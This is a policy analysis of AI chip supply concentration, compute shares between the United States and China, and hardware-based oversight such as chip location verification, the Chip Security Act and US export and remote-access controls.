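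But verification still needs a nearly complete count of the chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments can rule out secret development if they have accounted for nearly all AI chips and confirmed that the chips are doing something else. Barnett proposes tracking new chips from the factory to monitored data centres, which is much easier when there are few factories. A concentrated supply therefore helps verification too, even if no single country controls it. The hardest chips to count would be those already sold, those at military sites and those that a state stockpiled before the agreement.

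### Who makes and holds the world's AI compute

American firms accounted for 96% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025 (Nvidia 67%, Google 18% and Amazon 11%), according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, which cites Stanford's AI Index. These shares are by chip designer, not owner, since Nvidia sells most of its chips to other companies.

Stanford HAI's figures support the shares for Nvidia and Google. Of a total of 17.07 million H100-equivalents, Nvidia designed 11.38 million and Google 3.10 million. But the remaining 4% includes AMD, another American company, so it is not all Chinese.

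The 96% also appears to rest on incomplete data for the last quarter. The chart shows cumulative chip sales since 2022, and its source, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, does not subtract retired chips, so no company's total should fall. Yet the combined total for Amazon, AMD and Huawei drops from 3.08 million to 2.59 million between the third and fourth quarters. World compute grows by only 0.5 million in the fourth quarter, whereas Voronoi's infographic *Ranked* puts shipments in that quarter at about 4.5 million.

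| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped in the last quarter of 2025, by designer (Voronoi) | 97% (Nvidia 66%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%) | 3% (Huawei) |
| AI compute at the end of 2025, by owner (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*) | | Just over 5% |
| AI compute delivered since 2022, by country (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*) | 72% | About 10% |

China's share is much larger when counted by country than by designer because most of the compute in China came from abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, though the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the count by owner leaves out many of these chips, that would explain much of the gap between 5% and 10%.

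None of these figures is precise. For most individual chips, the top of Epoch AI's range is about twice the bottom, and the data behind the Stanford chart covered only five designers. Later data from Epoch AI also include Cambricon, but not Alibaba's or Baidu's chips. Counting chips instead of computing power gives a very different result. CSIS forecast 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China by the end of 2025, which would have given China almost a quarter of the two countries' total.

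### How fast the overseen share could shrink

A simple sum gives an idea of how long a large share could last. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose 4% of the world's AI compute is outside oversight and 96% inside, a ratio of 1 to 24. If the ratio doubles every year, outside compute catches up after log₂ 24, or about 4.6 years. If it grows 1.3-fold a year, catching up takes about 12 years. In general, the time is

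ln((1 − *s*) ÷ *s*) ÷ ln *g* years

where *s* is the share outside at the start and *g* is the yearly growth of the ratio.

| Share outside at the start | Years to reach half if the ratio grows 1.3-fold a year | Years to reach half if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 8.4 | 3.2 |

A starting ratio of 4% roughly fits chips of Chinese design, and 10% fits an oversight regime with no visibility into China. The ratio's yearly growth matters more than its starting value. The assumed growth is also demanding, because the ratio rises only if compute outside oversight grows faster than overseen compute. According to Stanford HAI, world AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If overseen compute kept up that pace, compute outside oversight would have to grow 4.3-fold a year in the slower case and 6.6-fold in the faster one.

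Published forecasts of Chinese output are well below that. They compare Huawei's yearly production with Nvidia's, measured in computing power. The last column extends each trend beyond the forecast period, which none of the forecasters does.

| Forecast | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | Yearly growth of the ratio | Year Huawei would match Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | 5% (2025) to 2% (2027) | 0.63 | Never |
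| Epoch AI, foreign memory running out | 3.8% (2026) to 1% (2028) | 0.51 | Never |
| Epoch AI, chips with Chinese memory only | 0.5% (2026) to 1% (2028) | 1.4 | About 2041 |
| Epoch AI, heavy memory smuggling in 2028 | 3.8% (2026) to 11% (2028) | 1.7 | About 2032 |

Only the smuggling case is near the faster illustration, and it depends on memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which those firms' governments could still control more tightly. The case that uses only Chinese memory is the best guide to lasting independence. Its growth rate is close to that of the slower illustration, but it starts much lower.

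These forecasts leave out Google and other American designers, as well as Huawei's Chinese rivals, but the two omissions roughly cancel out. Counting all American designers would lower Huawei's 3.8% in 2026 to about 2.6%. By IDC's count, the next four Chinese makers shipped about two-thirds as many chips as Huawei in the first half of 2026. Adding their chips, and assuming they perform as well as Huawei's, would bring the figure back to about 4%.

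Some forecasts for Chinese chipmakers sound much more dramatic because they measure shares of the Chinese market. China could supply nearly all its own AI chips and still have a small share of the world's AI compute. Bernstein expects domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese market to rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027, and Chinese capacity to exceed Chinese demand by 2028, according to the news site Forkast. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese firms will supply 86% of a $67 billion home market in 2030. Their sales would then be about $58 billion, half of what Nvidia earned from data centres in the year to January 2025, after growing about 29% a year from the $21 billion expected in 2026.

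Factory capacity also points to slow growth. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to grow by a third in 2026 and by another third in 2027, to 80,000 wafers a month. The estimate does not include factories that Huawei is building itself.

The ratio could rise quickly if growth in overseen compute slowed, for instance if American companies ran short of money or electricity. If overseen compute grew by only 50% a year while Chinese output doubled, a 4% share would reach half in about 11 years. A Chinese EUV machine could shorten that, and one participant in the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thought China had a serious chance of overtaking the United States in AI compute after 2030 for this reason.

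### Why a small share may be enough

Barnett points out that the number of untracked chips can matter more than their share of the world total. At the end of 2025, 4% of the world's AI compute was about 800,000 H100-equivalents, enough for eight simultaneous training runs of 100,000 chips each. If the untracked share stayed at 4% while world compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would amount to almost 9 million H100-equivalents two years later.

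Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold each year. At the low end, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years. At the high end, it would take fewer than 30 in two years. An overseer trying to stop everyone from reaching a fixed level of capability would therefore have to watch ever smaller sites, even if China made no more chips.

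Developers can also spread training over several sites. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents. In one case, the computers exchanged results only every 38 minutes. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with them. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), it is unlikely that anyone will ever train a leading model on large numbers of home computers.

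The same paper argues that oversight need only cover the most advanced models at any given time. Better methods help the developers with the most compute too, so they stay ahead and can use their models to build defences before others reach the same level. Barnett is less optimistic because, once a dangerous model exists, no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy, and a model able to automate AI research could soon produce a more dangerous one. The disagreement is partly about whether defences can keep pace. If they can, oversight can concentrate on the largest sites, where chip supply gives the most leverage. Otherwise, it has to prevent some models from existing anywhere, and a few hundred thousand untracked chips could be too many.

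### Will the chokepoint last long enough?

If AI systems powerful enough to decide a military or economic contest arrive within a few years, temporary control of chip supply may be enough to support oversight. If they arrive much later, a control imposed early may have lost most of its force by then. Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer needs six years after a control begins to get an adequate substitute. A control that began in 2022 would still work in 2027 but not in 2035, while one that began in 2032 would still work in 2035.

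That argument for waiting assumes that the buyer starts work on a substitute only when the control begins. China had been trying to replace foreign chips since at least 2006, so waiting would have preserved less leverage than in the example. It would also have given China more compute in the meantime. McGuire calculated in December 2025 that 3 million H200 chips would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. Four companies sharing those chips could each build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

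Chip features that support oversight also take time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that securely measure their own use, and another four years to get enough of them into service. Work that began in 2026 would finish between about 2031 and 2034. In the illustration that starts at 4%, outside compute reaches half by mid-2030, before the new chips are widespread, if the ratio doubles every year. If the ratio grows 1.3-fold a year, outside compute reaches half only in about 2038. The proposal therefore depends on the ratio growing at the slower rate, and on governments acting well before they are sure that they need it.

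CSIS takes nearly the opposite view, that the controls will have their full effect later, when a single leading model needs millions of chips and China can no longer improvise a large enough supply. In the near term, it argues, China can combine smuggled chips, weakened chips made for its market and domestic chips into clusters as large as America's biggest. National totals matter less, in its view, than whether one Chinese developer gets enough chips.

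The figures for 2025 support the first part of this argument in principle. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving users. China had about 10%, so a single developer using all of it would nearly have matched OpenAI. In practice, many Chinese companies share this compute and use much of it to serve customers. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI.

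The second part depends on compute needs continuing to rise. McGuire estimates that the compute used in leading training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The next table, another illustration, assumes that a leading run needs 300,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and that this need keeps growing 4.2-fold a year. It also assumes that Huawei makes 880,000 in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, and doubles its output every year.

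| Year | One leading run needs | Huawei's total output since the start of 2026 | Share of that output needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 million | 0.9 million | 34% |
| 2027 | 1.3 million | 2.6 million | 48% |
| 2028 | 5.3 million | 6.2 million | 86% |
| 2029 | 22 million | 13 million | 168% |

In this example, one favoured Chinese developer could keep up with the leading training runs until about 2028 on Huawei's chips alone, if it received all of them. By 2029 even the whole supply would be too small. Imported chips would delay the shortfall, as would longer training runs, which need fewer chips. The number of chips needed may also grow more slowly, since it cannot outpace the world's supply indefinitely. If growth in leading runs slowed to twofold a year, Huawei's output would keep up and the controls would weaken over time rather than strengthen.

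CSIS also warns that China has a strong reason to look for training methods that need fewer chips. Such a breakthrough would weaken both denial and monitoring, and the United States might learn of it only a year or two later.

Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. He recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, partly through export controls on chipmaking equipment. But such controls have also brought Chinese toolmakers customers they had struggled to win. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up a rival's own innovation, while very lenient ones let the rival keep getting around them.

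An agreement with China would bring its factories under oversight, so growing Chinese output would not by itself reduce the share of chip supply under oversight. The United States would probably have more to offer for such an agreement while Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips, though Beijing's limits on imports in 2026 suggest that the Chinese government may not value access to them much. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept the necessary inspections today, but might if they came to believe that the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

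## Would tracking rules push buyers away from US chips?

Few buyers are likely to give up American AI chips over tracking rules in the next few years, because no other supplier can sell them enough chips. That could change once Chinese chipmakers have chips to spare, especially if Washington's rules are hard to predict. By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring a way to track AI chips sold abroad. The Commerce Department had also begun to restrict who can rent computing power from American chips in foreign data centres. Those restrictions resemble the old satellite rules more closely than tracking does.

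### How a location check works

The most discussed way to verify a chip's location is to time a signal. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, modern Nvidia chips can already prove their identity with a secret key built into the processor. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only its own key could have produced. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay shows the farthest the chip could be from the server.

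Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 4 milliseconds comes from a chip at most 600 kilometres away. If a chip sold to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur were really in southern China, nearly 2,000 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 12 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up, so to fool the server they would have to extract the key and put it in a machine near the right address.

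*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared several methods and found this one the most promising. Satellite navigation works badly because its signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. The institute estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is far less than the $1 billion of Nvidia chips that smugglers took into China in three months, according to the Financial Times.

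The check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It can therefore distinguish Malaysia from China, but it cannot show who owns the chip or who is using it over the internet.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification for exported AI chips within 180 days. Two later drafts from the House Rules Committee, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) and *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), loosened this requirement.

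| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House draft, July 2025 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Location verification, by one of several methods | Any method that reliably shows whether someone has diverted them |
| Kill switches | Commerce must study ways to alter illicitly acquired chips | No instruction to require them | No instruction to require them |
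| Waiver if foreign chips compete | None | If extending US controls to foreign chips fails | If tracking unduly burdens US competitiveness and other powers fail |

Under the June 2026 text, the Commerce Department could accept inspections of the data centre, certificates from an American company that has kept control of its chips, timed signals, or another method that gives it enough confidence. It could ask more of some countries and companies than of others. An American cloud company in Malaysia might only have to sign a certificate, while a Malaysian competitor might have to answer timed signals. The requirement would cover only chips outside the United States that are designed or marketed for data centres.

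The March 2026 version required the department to demand a report whenever a check failed, but the June text lets the department decide whether to do so. Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal expertise, quotes the March wording in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. She also objects that inspections need only be "periodic", so an operator who knows the date could move incriminating equipment beforehand.

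The bill does not ban kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, claims it "explicitly forbids" them. The June text provides only that nothing in it directs the department to require one, and it leaves the department's other powers intact. Foreign buyers who distrust Washington may find that less reassuring than a ban.

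The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In November, reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping China get restricted Nvidia chips, increased the pressure to pass it. The Trump administration had not endorsed the bill by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act, according to Eastland. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

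### Back doors, the H20 and the Clipper chip

Opponents fear that foreign buyers will avoid tracked chips as some satellite buyers avoided ITAR parts. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups wrote to Congress that the requirements were burdensome and could cost too much without achieving their goal. The association later called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, an association member, had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also argued that the 2025 versions could give attackers new weaknesses to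 exploit.

China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged back doors, or hidden ways past security, in its H20 chip. Washington had just allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20 in China. Nellis and Martina's *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* links the summons to American calls for location verification. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and software experts said Nvidia could add location checks without weakening its chips' security.

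No law required the H20 to report its location, so the dispute suggests that even a proposal can damage trust. But it is weak evidence about buyers in other countries. The Chinese government wants its companies to use Chinese chips, and it later held back imports of the H200 as well. It therefore has more reason to exaggerate the danger than a government with no chipmaker to protect.

Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, cited the failure of the Clipper chip in a post rejecting kill switches and back doors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Under the 1993 Clipper plan, each phone's chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that let investigators recover the call's key.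 In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the checksum protecting this block had only 16 bits. A user could try false blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then talk without the government being able to listen. Few people outside the government bought the phones, and the plan was abandoned within a few years.

Clipper is good evidence that customers reject a product if a government holds its keys and they can buy an alternative. In the 1990s they could, because strong encryption without government access was already on sale. Location checks are less comparable, because Clipper would have exposed the contents of calls, whereas a timed signal reveals a chip's rough location but not its data. A kill switch would be closer to Clipper, because it would give someone other than the owner power over the product.

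Nvidia itself has since adopted tracking. In December 2025 it described software that data centre operators install to monitor their chips. Nvidia said its servers can only read the data and that nobody can disable a chip remotely, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software, called Fleet Intelligence, for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

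Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the number that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, no penalties for refusing. So it is too early to know whether Nvidia will lose any customers over the requirement.

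### Do buyers have anywhere else to go?

Supporters of tracking reply that it could let the United States sell chips to more countries. CNAS (2024) pointed out that officials cannot see who holds a chip after export, so they apply controls to whole countries regardless of the user. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that with verification Washington could "ship more chips to countries that are maybe semi-trusted" (*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*).

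Some sellers would accept that bargain. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. But the bill guarantees nothing in return. The June text would require the department to impose tracking, but only to send Congress any recommendations it had for looser export rules. The July 2025 draft went a little further by suggesting faster licences for chips with better security.

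Switching would also be far more expensive than it was for satellites. DeepSeek's founder reportedly estimated that one Nvidia B300 does the work of four of Huawei's Ascend chips, each at about half the price. If so, Huawei's hardware costs twice as much for the same work. The premium for the early ITAR-free satellites was about 6%.

Suppose a data centre can do the same work with $100 million of Nvidia chips or $200 million of Huawei chips, and that losing access to Nvidia later would cost it $300 million. Staying with Nvidia saves $100 million, so switching makes financial sense only if the chance of losing access is more than one in three. Tracking rules alone would be unlikely to convince buyers that the risk is that high. But for work limited by memory speed, the two chips offer similar value for money, so even a small risk could lead buyers to switch.

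Huawei would also need enough chips to supply these buyers. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, if a tenth of the demand for Nvidia's computing power moved to Huawei, Huawei's entire 2026 output would cover only 38% of that demand, leaving nothing for China.

Confirmed orders for Chinese AI chips from outside China are hard to find. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. Global Times (2026) predicted that Asian countries would diversify away from American technology and create opportunities for Chinese chipmakers, but named no buyer. The lack of confirmed orders does not prove that buyers are content with American rules. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, so customers may be avoiding them for fear of breaking the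 rules as well as because of price and scarcity.

### The 2025 worldwide rule and its replacement

The US government has tried twice in two years to control AI chips in countries that are not its adversaries. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy freely, while most other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import, though approved data centre operators could get more. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would burden American companies and harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

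The rule therefore never had a chance to drive buyers away. The department formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the same document that introduced a control on remote access.

That control closes a gap in location verification, which cannot stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay in Malaysia. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced the control in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the control also covers renting chips to train models for such companies.

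The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 16,000 units, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. At full speed, that many chips would reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 11 weeks, although real runs take longer. A Chinese company renting just under the limit could therefore still train a substantial model. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

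The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The burden therefore falls mainly on local companies. Rudometkin worried about "vilifying an entire region" and said honest customers who had passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

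Like ITAR's see-through rule, this control applies to controlled American items inside foreign products, whatever their share of the value. Also like ITAR, it still applies after the chip is sold. A data centre that bought its chips legally needs a new authorisation if it later starts renting enough of their computing power to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

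Data centres that earn much of their income from Chinese companies have the strongest reason to seek other chips, while this part of the rule means little more than paperwork for those with no Chinese customers. China's Commerce Ministry objected on 17 November that the rule interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, according to Global Times. Its objection is not evidence that any third country intends to change suppliers.

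### Which designs reduce substitution?

A narrow control list gives fewer buyers a reason to leave US suppliers, but the evidence that narrow lists keep buyers is mixed. The 2014 satellite reform came too late to test this. The 2007 rule on military uses in China was narrow, yet it stopped most American sales of the listed goods to the affected importers, apparently because exporters could not tell which buyers had military ties.

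The Chip Security Act covers a narrow range of goods that excludes consumer chips. The remote-access rule has a high threshold, but it also depends on what a supplier knows about its customer's customers. Being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and if a data centre refuses to provide information, the supplier must resolve that warning sign. Suppliers might respond as they did in 2007 and avoid legitimate customers whose business is hard to check.

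Buyers have fewer alternatives when supplier countries act together. When the United States restricted satellite exports alone, the European manufacturer Astrium could take the orders. CoCom's joint controls lasted 45 years despite violations, and Dutch and Japanese cooperation on chipmaking tools has left China with few other places to buy the most advanced machines. Tracking rules would need less foreign help at first because American companies design nearly all the AI chips sold outside China, but Washington could not recruit Huawei without Beijing's consent.

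**The government could review tracking rules when a foreign equivalent appears.** American law has long had a foreign-availability test, but the government exempted encryption from it in 1996, when the test mattered most. The June 2026 text would require a yearly assessment of foreign AI chips. It would also let the Commerce Department waive tracking if it found an undue burden on American competitiveness, a conflict with national security, and no adequate remedy under its other powers. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

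No one has tried this waiver, and it might come too late. It would apply only once enough foreign chips were on the market to cause problems. By then, some data centres would have rewritten their software for Huawei and might have little reason to change back, like satellite builders that had redesigned around European parts. A waiver would also end mandatory tracking just as the world's chips were becoming harder to oversee.

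Washington has not yet offered buyers of AI chips predictable licences. It published a worldwide rule and dropped it within four months, stopped and restarted sales of the H20, and imposed new licences on five countries with an interim rule that could still change after public comment. The legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules. The department had also supported a bill to give it power over such services, and Nvidia is now urging Congress to pass such a law. American satellite firms had blamed their lost sales more on slow licensing than on refusals. Fast, consistent decisions for data centres that accept verification would address that problem.

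If every supplier's chips faced the same check, buyers could not avoid it by switching suppliers. The nuclear safeguards that Gallagher and colleagues studied come closest to a precedent, but no government has done the same for AI chips. Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's own system. A timed signal needs a secret key inside the chip, so Huawei would have to cooperate for it to work on Huawei chips. Inspectors could count any maker's chips, but the American bill would send them only to look for chips under American control.

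Countries that host data centres could use their own laws to cover chips from every maker. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If the requirement applies to Chinese chips too, an operator in Malaysia could not avoid it by buying from Huawei, and the Malaysian government would hold the records.
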